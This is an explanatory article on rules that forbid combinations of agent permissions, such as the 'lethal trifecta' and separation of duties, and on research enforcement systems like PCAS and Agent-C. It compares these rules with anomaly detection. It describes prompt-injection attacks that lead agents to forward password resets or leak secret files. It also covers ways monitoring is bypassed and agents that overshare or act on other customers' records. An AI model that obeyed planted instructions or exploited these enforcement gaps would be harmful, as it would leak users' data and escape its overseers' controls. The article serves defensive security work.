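# Why rules against named combinations of actions cannot catch harms nobody anticipated, and how they differ from anomaly detection

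## Agents, permissions and rules about combinations

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, databases and code, and restrain them partly with named-combination rules, which forbid a listed set, sequence or data flow of actions even when each action alone is allowed. For example, a rule might bar an agent that can read the customer database from also sending email outside the company. Such a rule catches only the combinations it lists. Statistical anomaly detection instead flags behaviour that is improbable given records of usual behaviour, and it needs no description of any harm. The two methods fail in different cases, and the difference matters most for harms that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

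### One task from request to finish

Suppose an analyst at a software company asks an agent to pull last quarter's cancellations, check them against notes on the company wiki, and post a summary in the team's chat channel. The model can only produce text, so it queries the database by writing a tool call, which is a single request to a tool, with arguments. Software around the model runs the query and returns the rows as text. The model then makes a second call to read the wiki page and a third to post the summary, and writes a final message to the analyst confirming that the summary is posted. Everything from the request to that final message is one session. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the session's trace.

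The model only proposes the query, and other software executes it. The enforcement point is the step between the two, where a program checks a proposed action before it takes effect. If the check fails, the query does not run and the model receives a refusal instead of rows.

At its simplest, the check uses a list of permissions. A permission is the right to use one tool or one function of a tool. This is close to the definition in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where a permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Permissions are coarse. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent has and whether a specific call, with its argument values and in its session, is allowed. If the software offers a refund tool and accepts any well-formed amount and destination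 the model supplies, the model in effect determines who gets paid.

Usually no person is watching when the rules are enforced. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) reports that only 21% of executives said they had complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The figure comes from an industry consortium's briefing and is probably rough, but it is consistent with people using agents to avoid approving every step.

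### Why approving each action does not approve the sequence

Each of the analyst's three calls is unobjectionable. If the summary goes to an outside address instead of the team channel, the database query and the email each still look ordinary. A check that receives one call at a time cannot connect them, so it cannot detect that the email contains rows from the customer database.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a version of this problem. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure passed its own check, but together the disclosures could add up to more than the user had agreed to. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose, it exceeded the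 limit in 20 of 60, a difference well within chance. A guard that kept a running total, and refused any action once the total passed the limit, reduced the failures to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs.

The 22 in 60 is little evidence of how often office agents overshare, because the task was synthetic, a second model (Gemma-4) never failed it, and the Qwen agent itself never failed on a baseline version with what the study calls clean intent. The comparison between the guards is more informative. Screening actions individually made almost no difference, while keeping a running total fixed the problem. But the running total worked because somebody had specified in advance what to add up and where to stop. It is therefore also a named-combination rule, and it works well for the harm its designers anticipated.

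### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) named the best-known dangerous combination of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created.

The danger arises because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page or email as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish whose instructions are whose. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, a technique that Willison had earlier named prompt injection. In his example, the attacker emails the victim's assistant, claims that the victim wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address, and asks the assistant to delete them afterwards. The mailbox contains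 both the untrusted content and the private data, and the assistant can send that data out by email.

This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities. Without access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If the agent reads only trusted text, it never sees the planted instruction, and if it has no outside channel, it cannot send the data out. But each ability is useful by itself, and Willison notes that reading private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. Banning any single ability would prevent too much ordinary work, which is the argument for a rule about the combination.

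People assemble the trifecta without meaning to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, makes each new connection easy. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who links an agent to the data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the customer support system for daily work. An instruction planted in any of these can draw data out of all the others. Sometimes a single tool provides the whole trifecta. Willison points to a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests that could leak the private material. A rule that looks for two or more suspicious tools together would miss this connector because it is only one tool.

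Security firms have since built products around the idea. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, draws a graph of the tool sequences available to an agent and marks those that lead from untrusted input through sensitive data to an outside channel. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), called the technique promising but still in its early stages.

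The trifecta is only one dangerous combination. According to TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, security analysts often pick different trios, and some include the ability to change other company systems, for example by reconfiguring network devices or modifying databases. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to wipe a database table does serious harm without sending any data out.

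### Separation of duties

Accountants had rules about combinations long before agents existed. An employee who can both create a payment and approve it can pay himself, so firms give the two powers to different people. This is called separation (or segregation) of duties. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, revised in May 2025, still list it among the controls that a federal manager should design.

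Computer security adopted the same idea in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder called it separation of privilege and credited it to R. Needham, who had pointed out the advantage of a lock that needs two keys in 1973. They wrote that once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock (quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

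Present-day software implements the principle as a list of forbidden combinations. Okta, a company that sells identity management, lets customers declare pairs of rights that no user may hold together, such as "Create Purchase Order" and "Approve Purchase Order". A rule can also cover two groups of rights, and anyone who holds a right from each group violates it. Okta tells customers to review these rules periodically as business processes and rights change, which implies that the list goes out of date.

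*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents, using a small bank as an example. If the case handler has no access to payments, the bank cannot compensate a client. If the handler has direct access, the handler can do it alone. If the handler may only request a payment and a separate reviewer may only approve it, compensation takes both. Classical separation of duties aims for this last arrangement, in which the work still gets done. A rule against the trifecta is cruder, because it usually just removes the ability to do the work. Adding a second agent does not automatically separate duties. Chen and colleagues studied coding agents that can start further agents, and found that the new ones often held the same powers independently, so each could still act alone.

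### A company with fifteen permissions

A small rule set makes this easier to examine. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes TechCorp, a fictional software company with departments for finance, security, engineering, customer success, data and analytics, and legal and compliance. TechCorp's agents can hold 15 permissions.

| What the agent may do | Permissions |
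| --- | --- |
| Read | `database_read`, `email_read`, `github_read`, `salesforce_read`, `jira_read`, `confluence_read`, `file_read_uploaded`, `slack_read` |
| Write, create or run | `jira_write`, `code_execute`, `slack_write`, `export_file`, `pull_request_create` |
| Contact the outside | `http_request`, `email_send_external` |

Confluence is the internal wiki, Jira is the issue tracker, Salesforce stores customer records, and `http_request` is the permission to contact a web address.

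Three layers determine which permissions an agent gets for a task. The first is a fixed ceiling on the permissions its department may ever hold. The second is a trained classifier that predicts from the task description which of those permissions the task needs. The third is a filter that applies TechCorp's two combination rules, which forbid combining `database_read` with either `email_send_external` or `http_request`. If the first two layers would grant a forbidden pair, the filter removes the permission for outside communication and keeps `database_read`.

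Noyan's rules come from the trifecta but omit untrusted content. This makes them stricter, because they prohibit an agent from having both database access and an outside channel even if it reads nothing suspicious. They are also much narrower than the trifecta, because `database_read` is the only private source they list, and customer records, email and source code require other permissions.

Even two rules can obstruct legitimate work. While revising the policy, Noyan gave Data and Analytics permission to make web requests, because analysts fetch live outside data for their reports. The department also works from the company database. Its agents may need either permission, but a report that uses both in one task would break the second rule. Noyan also concedes that `http_request` covers calls to the company's own servers as well as the public internet, so the rule will block harmless internal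 traffic unless it distinguishes internal from external addresses. TechCorp is a useful example because its combination rules fit in one sentence. It is not evidence that such rules work, because Noyan has published the policy and 600 synthetic tasks but has not yet run the full design against agents.

### What counts as unanticipated

Unanticipated harm is harm by a route that the rule writers had not described when they wrote the rules. The term only makes sense relative to a particular rule set and date. A leak from the database by outside email was unanticipated at TechCorp until somebody wrote down the first pair. It makes no difference at TechCorp's enforcement point whether a researcher elsewhere had already blogged about the route. There are three kinds of unanticipated harm, and they need different repairs.

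One source of unanticipated harm is a new combination of known actions. An Engineering agent with `github_read` and `http_request` could copy private source code to an outside address. TechCorp's policy names both permissions, but neither of its rules mentions them together. Invariant Labs notes that an agent may combine its available tools in any way at runtime, so a full security review would have to consider every combination. TechCorp's two rules cover only two pairs and leave nearly all the other combinations unexamined.

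Another kind involves an action that the rules have no category for or that the enforcement point cannot observe. Noyan imagines an agent that checks the company's AI training software for vulnerabilities and can reach both the internet and the model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model. None of TechCorp's 15 permissions covers access to model weights, so nobody could write a rule against that combination without first adding one. A program run through `code_execute` may also open a network connection that the enforcement point cannot observe, and a rule about `http_request` will not catch it unless something else confines the program. Chen and colleagues found a real case of this sort in the coding agent OpenCode. Its planning mode restricts the ordinary file editor but leaves the command line open, and of the 599 outcomes they examined, the planning mode and the unrestricted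 mode could reach the same 537.

A category can also become outdated while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, which offer tools to agents. Of those with more than one published version, half had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses between versions, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. A change of host may be innocent, but a rule that refers to a tool by name will still apply to whatever now uses that name.

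The remaining kind is a permitted combination that causes harm. The people who wrote the rules considered the combination and allowed it for good reason. A Customer Success agent, for example, needs both `email_read` and `email_send_external` to read email and answer customers, but it can also use them to send one customer's contract to another. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which several agents share systems. Companies set permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change by the hour, so an agent may have permission to alter a ticket that currently belongs to another agent's task. The paper also examines whether blocking such interference prevents the damage, or whether an agent can still cause it through actions within its own authority.

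Some harms of this kind do not show up in any single session. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when the busy block is an ordinary meeting and a different free slot when the block is a confidential interview. Each offer is proper by itself, but the choice of slot reveals which kind of meeting she has. They prove that a monitor that has access to only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in this way in their 80 test runs, so agents are not yet known to do this regularly, even though the gap in monitoring has been demonstrated.

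None of these definitions mentions an attacker. The contract that goes to the wrong customer does the same damage whether a planted instruction caused it or an agent picked the wrong attachment by mistake. According to Help Net Security's report, agents with excessive access can likewise cause damage through ordinary operation. Permission rules also apply regardless of motive, so TechCorp's filter withholds outside email from an agent with database access whether the agent is compromised, error-prone or reliable.

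## How a rule reaches its verdict, and what happens when none applies

TechCorp's filter withholds a permission before a session begins. Other systems leave an agent's permissions in place and check each call as the agent proposes it. An agent can then have access to both a database and outside email, and the software intervenes only if the agent tries to use both in the same session.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

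Suppose TechCorp applied its rule against combining `database_read` with `email_send_external` to an agent's calls instead of its permissions. An agent has queried the database for overdue renewals and now proposes to email the list to an outside sales partner. The enforcement software handles the proposed email call in five steps.

1. It intercepts the call, so the email waits before it reaches the mail server.
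2. It assigns the call to a category. The call contains only a tool name, a recipient and some text, so the software compares the recipient's address with the company's own domains and files the call under `email_send_external`.
3. It updates the record of the session. The record already contains `database_read` from the earlier query, and the software provisionally adds the new call.
4. It compares the updated record with each rule, and finds both members of a forbidden pair.
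5. It returns a verdict, which can be to allow the call, deny it or ask a human. Here it denies the call, and the model receives a refusal.

If the agent had proposed to post the list in Slack instead, the software would have found no match, because neither of TechCorp's rules mentions Slack. The outcome would then have depended on the default verdict.

The verdict depends on the categories as much as on the session record. If someone has mistakenly listed the partner's domain as internal, the software classifies the message as internal mail and lets it through, even though the rule is correct.

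PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems), a research system released in February 2026 and since renamed FORGE, follows these steps closely. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), PCAS suspends the call and identifies the message that led to it. It then waits until its record includes everything the call depends on. The wait matters when several agents work at once, because a database result recorded a moment late would be missing from the comparison. PCAS then evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the call, PCAS blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If at least one rule allows the call and none denies it, the call proceeds. If no rule allows or denies the call, PCAS applies a default.

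When PCAS denies an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which may then try another way of doing the task. The system in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) instead revokes the whole session when one of its runtime checks fires. Returning an explanation preserves more of the agent's work, but it also lets the agent keep running even if it has read a planted instruction.

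The software can require human approval without a separate mechanism by denying a call until the session record contains an approval. The test setup for Agent-C, another research system, includes a tool that only records the user's confirmation, so that rules can require that record before the agent goes ahead.

### Sets, sequences and data flows

The simplest form of rule lists a set of permissions. Let H be the set of permissions an agent holds and F a forbidden set. The rule is:

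deny if F ⊆ H

In words, the software denies if H includes every permission in F. For TechCorp's first rule, F is {`database_read`, `email_send_external`}. An agent with H = {`database_read`, `slack_write`, `email_send_external`} violates the rule, and removing either of F's permissions from H resolves the violation. H can also stand for the permissions the agent has used so far in the session, as in the sales partner example.

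A set rule ignores order and content. An agent that emails a caterer and then queries the database breaks TechCorp's rule, although the email could not have contained any database rows. The advantage of a set rule is that software can check it against the agent's permissions before the agent runs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* describes a system that does this in its first phase. Software examines the requested tools together and either issues a time-limited token for the session or refuses with an explanation. In the second phase, the system classifies each resource as the agent accesses it.

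Sequence rules take order into account. For example, a company might forbid an agent to delete a file that nobody has approved for deletion:

for every step t, if call t is delete(x), then some earlier call s < t is approve(x)

Without the x, approval to delete one file would cover every later deletion. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which is designed around rules like this one. In one example, a shop's customer service agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. The rule requires that the agent has already called the tool that looks up a user by email address, that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to that user. A rule that only required a lookup would let the agent open an order after a failed lookup, or somebody else's order after a successful one.

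Data-flow rules follow information from one step to another. A rule against sending customer data to an outside address needs a definition of what it means for an action to carry customer data:

Customer(a) holds if a returned customer records, or if a depends on some earlier b for which Customer(b) holds

deny a if External(a) and Customer(a)

The definition refers to itself, so the label passes along a chain of any length. Suppose one agent reads customer records and writes a summary to a file, and a second agent reads the file and emails it to a consultant. The rule denies the email even though the second agent never accessed the customer records directly. A set rule applied only to the second agent's permissions would not detect a violation.

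PCAS expresses such rules in Datalog, a simple logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Its one-line rule for the lethal trifecta denies an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used to write a given sentence, so PCAS treats every message from a model as depending on everything in the conversation history that the model received. Once an agent has read customer records, PCAS treats everything it writes with those records in its history as derived from them, even an unrelated email. Within a single agent's session, the data-flow rule therefore works much like the sequence rule "no outside email after reading customer records". The data-flow rule is more precise when several agents work together, because an agent whose history contains no customer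 data can still write to outsiders.

### Toxic flow analysis, PCAS and Agent-C in tests

Toxic flow analysis, a graph technique from Invariant Labs, searches for dangerous sequences before an agent acts. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the software labels each tool with properties such as how far to trust it and how sensitive its data is, then scores the dangerous sequences. It can use the agent's configuration and data from agents already running.

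Invariant Labs released the technique in July 2025 as a preview within a scanning tool. The scanner reports possible flows but does not block them, leaving any action to the owner. The announcement includes no figures for how many real problems the scanner finds or how many of its warnings are false. The results also depend on correct labels. If the scanner treats a document store as trusted when outsiders can write to it, the dangerous sequence will appear in the graph without a warning.

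PCAS and Agent-C do block calls, and both have been tested. In the most direct PCAS test, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had access to an email tool and a file system with secrecy levels. It had to summarise an outside document that contained planted instructions to send top-secret files to an external address. Without monitoring, the agent sent the secret merger plans in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With PCAS, no data leaked in any of the three configurations tested, and the agent still completed the harmless version of the task five times out of five in each. Five trials is a very small sample, but the difference between 5 leaks out of 5 and 0 out of 5 is large, and it is what one would expect if the software stops the email from being sent.

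A second test used a group of agents that search US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug labels for evidence that a class of drugs causes some health outcome. A sequence rule required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before it queried the labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without PCAS and none with it. PCAS refused the monitored agents 40 times, and they then requested approval and tried again. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without PCAS.

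An agent can still complete its task after a rule blocks one of its actions. Palumbo and colleagues also tested three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. Every agent had the company's policy in its prompt, and in one of the two conditions PCAS also enforced it. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The gain was largest where PCAS had blocked an action. The agent learns from a refusal which requirement it has missed, and on these tasks it can often still meet that requirement.

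*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes a competing system, summarises the earlier PCAS results, from February, as a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in monitored runs. The percentage seems to count more than broken rules, since it is below 100% even though there were no violations. The later breakdown by task is therefore easier to interpret.

Agent-C checks each call as part of generating it. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and gives the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. If no continuation of the session could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With openly available models, it can go back to the last acceptable part of the call and have the model rewrite only the rest. With models such as Claude and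 GPT-5, which outsiders can use only through their companies' servers, it has to request the whole call again. If the model produces no acceptable call within the retry limit, Agent-C records an error and no call goes through.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 tasks in each setting in which a simulated user tried to get the agent to break the policy. These are some of the results on the retail tasks:

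| Agent | Ordinary tasks that followed the policy | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy | Adversarial tasks ending in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, unrestricted | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

The researchers translated the written policy into rules, and Agent-C allows only calls that comply with them. The 100% scores therefore show that the software works and that the translation captured the policy well, but a policy with large gaps would have produced the same scores. The researchers also compiled the list of harmful actions for the adversarial tasks by hand, so the test included only harms that somebody had thought of.

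Some of Agent-C's gain in completion comes from how completion is defined. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an unrestricted agent that served the customer but skipped a required step gets no credit. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C completed 35.8%, fewer than the 38.7% completed by the older rule system AgentSpec, although AgentSpec followed the policy on only 79% of tasks. Agent-C was also slower than the unrestricted agent, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B compared with 333.

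### What such rules do well

The software always returns the same verdict for the same record, call and rules, which a language model acting as judge does not guarantee. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a language model that reads a written policy and judges whether an agent has followed it. Agents under DynaGuard still tried to retrieve customer details before identifying the customer, and one cancelled somebody else's reservation. However, if a language model assigns the categories a rule uses, such as whether a document is sensitive, the rule is only as consistent as that model.

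When PCAS denies an action, it returns a trace of the facts and rules that led to the denial. For example, the trace might show that a message goes to an external address and depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. An administrator who thinks the denial is wrong can find the fact or rule responsible and change it. Software can also check Datalog rules before anyone uses them, for example to find rules that contradict each other or that a broader rule makes redundant.

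The most important advantage is that the check happens before the email leaves or the refund goes through, so there is nothing to undo. The check can also be quick. With 32 agents running at once, the median PCAS check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server, while a model takes seconds to write its next message. The extra exchanges with the model after a refusal take longer. In the secret-files test, they raised the average time from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

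### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed mathematically that there are limits on which policies can be enforced by any monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to violate a policy. These limits exist because the monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it might have done in other circumstances.

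Let P(σ) mean that a run σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run separately. A program satisfies it if P(σ) is true of every run σ the program can produce.
2. Later steps cannot redeem a bad beginning. If P is false of a partial run, it is false of every continuation of that run.
3. A violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then P is already false of some finite beginning of σ.

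Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous in the ordinary sense.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, it allows any action except a send and stops the program if it tries to send. TechCorp's rule about the database and outside email would work the same way if the order mattered. A rule against deletion without earlier approval is also a safety property, because later approval cannot undo the violation.

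A rule that an agent must close every file it opens fails the second condition, because a session that would break the rule if it ended now may still satisfy it if the agent closes the file at the next step. Agent-C still lets people write such rules. If the model tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error. It can refuse to certify the session, but its guarantee covers only sessions that end properly.

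Restrictions on information flow fail the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that happened. One example is the scheduling assistant that Pandey and colleagues described, which offers a different free slot when the busy block is a confidential interview.

Monitors can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy than the one people want. PCAS does this by treating every message as depending on everything the model has read. If a rule denied all outside messages that depend on the confidential entry, the assistant could not offer either slot, so it could not leak anything through its choice, but it also could not schedule the meeting. Schneider pointed out that a stricter policy always preserves safety, even one that permits no runs.

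Researchers have since relaxed Schneider's assumptions. His monitors could only stop the program, but *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes monitors that can also skip an action or insert a new one. These can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor that could close files itself could enforce the rule about open files. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's enforcement point, for instance, can hold back an outgoing email but can only record the arrival of one from a customer.

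These results all take the policy as given. Schneider's theorem starts with a defined policy P and determines whether a monitor can enforce it. If the people who wrote P did not describe a harmful run, that run satisfies P, and a monitor that enforces P perfectly will let it finish. Palumbo and colleagues likewise say of their own system that if a policy omits a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

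### When no rule matches

The default verdict applies to every call that the rules do not mention. If the default is to allow, the rules list the exceptions and everything else passes. TechCorp's combination filter allows by default, which is why it lets an agent hold both `github_read` and `http_request`.

With default deny, the list contains what the agent may do. An allowlist of combinations reverses the set formula. If H is again the set of permissions an agent holds, or has used, the software allows H only if it fits inside some listed set A:

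allow if H ⊆ A for some listed A

Suppose one listed set for Engineering is {`github_read`, `jira_read`, `slack_write`}, and no listed set contains both `github_read` and `http_request`. An agent that needs both for a task is refused, even though nobody thought about the danger of copying source code to an outside address. Refusing unlisted combinations is the main way fixed rules can stop one that nobody anticipated. Noyan proposes generating the list automatically: a language model would read the company's policy and derive the combinations that its authorised workflows need. The system would deny or flag any other combination.

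The default also affects how people have to write rules, as two policies that Palumbo and colleagues used in the secret-files test show. One only states what to allow, such as reading files at or below the agent's clearance. With default allow, it would have no effect, because the reads it doesn't mention would pass too. The other denies outside email that combines untrusted and sensitive material. On its own, with default deny, it would leave the agent unable to do anything, because it allows no actions.

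A company can use different defaults for different actions. TechCorp's department ceilings are an allowlist of single permissions, but its combination filter allows by default. Noyan sorts the 15 permissions into tiers, which set how confident the classifier must be that a task needs a permission before the agent gets it. Opening a pull request is in the default-deny tier, exporting a file requires a justification, and reading a file the user has uploaded is in the default-permit tier.

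Default deny also blocks legitimate work that nobody listed. When Noyan had a language model write 600 plausible tasks for TechCorp, a check against the department ceilings found 46 cases in which a task needed a permission that its department could not have. These were realistic tasks that the policy had omitted, not malformed requests. Because the tasks are synthetic, the count is not an estimate of how often this happens in real companies, but it shows how easily a policy written with specific workflows in mind can leave out legitimate work.

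Palumbo and colleagues measured the loss more directly on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. They ran a GPT-4o agent on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks, five times each under every policy. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself helps the agent stay on task.

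| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No enforced policy | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Allowlist of tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Rules on the origin of each action's target | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Strict information flow | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict policy refuses any consequential action once the agent has untrusted content in its context. It stopped the agent from completing about 60% of the tasks it otherwise could, because much office work consists of reading something from outside and acting on it. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an attached file, the file is untrusted and the payment is consequential. The policy comes from FIDES, another system whose planner can hide untrusted results from the model and reveal them selectively. The 33.2% is the policy's result within PCAS, so the original FIDES might block fewer tasks.

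The policy on where each action's target came from is more lenient. It checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination comes from an acceptable source, so an agent can still take some actions after reading untrusted text. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under this policy as under strict information flow, but attacks succeeded slightly more often. The policy still lost about a quarter of the tasks that the agent completed with no enforced policy.

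Enforcement led to these losses but improved results in the customer service tests. The difference probably lies in what an agent can do after a refusal. An agent that forgot to ask for the customer's consent can ask and continue, but one that has read an untrusted document cannot undo that, and under the strict policy no later step makes the payment acceptable. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might find more ways to finish a task within the rules, but it could not get around a refusal that applies to every consequential action.

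The allowlist of tools lost the fewest tasks. For each task, a language model predicted which tools the user's request would require, and the agent could use only those. Still, 3.1% of attacks succeeded, presumably because some attacks need only the tools that the task requires. An allowlist blocks actions and combinations that are not on it, but it does not prevent an agent from doing harm with those it allows.

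Default deny also covers only the calls that reach the enforcement point. PCAS checks tool calls and web requests made through the software libraries it monitors, so a program that opens a raw network connection bypasses it. In the AgentDojo test, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks still succeeded under the two PCAS policies after Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting those whose harmful calls PCAS had blocked. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which PCAS did not check.

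## Why combinations nobody named get through

A company that finds default deny too burdensome will allow by default, as TechCorp's combination filter does. Rules regularly stop harms that their writers never imagined, so it is nearly, but not strictly, true that such a filter cannot stop anything nobody thought of.

### The argument in premises

1. A rule fires only if its condition holds for the proposed call and the session record.
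2. People wrote the conditions with particular harms in mind.
3. Under default allow, a call that meets no condition goes through.

It follows that a harmful session whose calls meet no condition will run to its end.

This conclusion needs only the first and third premises, and neither concerns what the rule writers foresaw. Concluding that every unanticipated harm gets through would also require that a harm nobody described never meets a condition. The second premise does not establish that, because a condition describes a type of action and holds for every session that includes an action of that type, even sessions the rule writers never imagined.

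The harmful sessions that get through are those that meet none of the rules' conditions. These would be the same as the harmful sessions the rule writers didn't describe only if the rules caught exactly the cases the writers had in mind.

In practice R and D differ in both directions. Suppose whoever wrote TechCorp's first rule pictured an attacker who plants an instruction in a support email so that the agent emails him the customer table. The rule also stops an agent that attaches the wrong database export to a newsletter, and one that decides unprompted to back up the table to an outside mailbox. The rule's writer described neither, but both require `database_read` and `email_send_external`. If the same attacker instead has the agent post the table in a Slack channel that TechCorp shares with another company, the harm the writer feared gets through because the rule does not include `slack_write`.

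### Prior coverage in network security

The same dispute is much older in network security. Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns associated with known attacks. *Generative Intrusion Detection and Prevention on Data Stream* (Seo and Yoon, 2023) states the strong version of the claim, that signatures cannot detect an unknown attack in time because nobody has written a signature for it yet.

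By contrast, in a message to the Snort mailing list, *Zero day attack protection*, Esler (2013) reported that his colleagues who wrote Snort's rules "quite often" examined a vulnerability and found that an existing rule already covered it. They called this prior coverage and only added a reference to the old rule. Esler worked for the company that developed Snort and gave no figures, so his message shows that prior coverage happens but not how often.

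Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested Snort with an old official rule set against 356 severe attacks. The rules should in theory have covered 173 of the attacks, and the other 183 were new to them. Snort detected an average of 17% of the new attacks and 54% of the known ones. Holm then examined how Snort had detected the new attacks, how prone the signatures involved were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, and conservatively estimated the detection rate for new attacks at 8.2%.

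The strong claim is therefore false, although the old rules missed more than four-fifths of the new attacks. They also missed nearly half of the known attacks, so describing an attack in advance did not guarantee that Snort would detect it.

Holm's percentages do not apply to agents. A network signature often describes particular strings of data, which an attacker can change, while an agent rule usually describes a kind of action, such as sending email outside the company. Every leak by outside email involves that action, however the attacker words the instructions. Broad agent rules would therefore probably catch a larger share of new attacks than Snort did, but also flag more harmless work.

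The objection is right that rules can block routes their writers didn't know about, but only if those routes fall within a category the rules forbid. The rules miss any route outside those categories, even one that security researchers have known about for years.

### Counting the sets that TechCorp's rules leave alone

TechCorp's policy is small enough that we can count the combinations outside its categories. The count ignores the department ceilings and the task classifier, treats the two forbidden pairs as the whole rule set, and assumes an agent could hold any selection of the 15 permissions. Each permission is either in the set or not, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets.

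A set breaks a rule if it contains `database_read` and at least one of the two outside channels, `email_send_external` and `http_request`. The outside channels can appear in three ways: email alone, web requests alone or both. The other 12 permissions can each be in or out, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 possibilities. The totals are:

sets with a forbidden pair: 3 × 4,096 = 12,288

sets that pass: 32,768 − 12,288 = 20,480

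The first total supports the objection. Nobody at TechCorp had to describe 12,288 dangerous sets, because a rule about a pair applies to every larger set that contains it.

However, these totals make the rules look broader than they are in practice, because most of the 32,768 sets are large, and a large set is more likely to contain any given pair. According to Noyan, a task typically requires only two to four permissions. The two rules forbid 171 of the 1,925 sets of that size, or about 9%.

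One of the small sets that pass contains only `salesforce_read` and `email_send_external`. TechCorp copies its Salesforce customer records to its data warehouse, where an agent reads them with `database_read`. The filter withholds outside email from an agent that reads a customer's record in the warehouse, but an agent that reads the same record in Salesforce can email it to anyone. The filter treats the two sessions differently because its rules refer to the permission rather than the records.

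TechCorp could forbid this pair too, which would bring the number of forbidden sets to 16,384, half of the total. But an agent that answers a customer's question about a contract may well have to look up the account in Salesforce and then email the customer. The third rule would prevent it from doing both in one task. Noyan describes combination prohibitions as "deterministic but coarse", and here the coarseness would probably block legitimate work.

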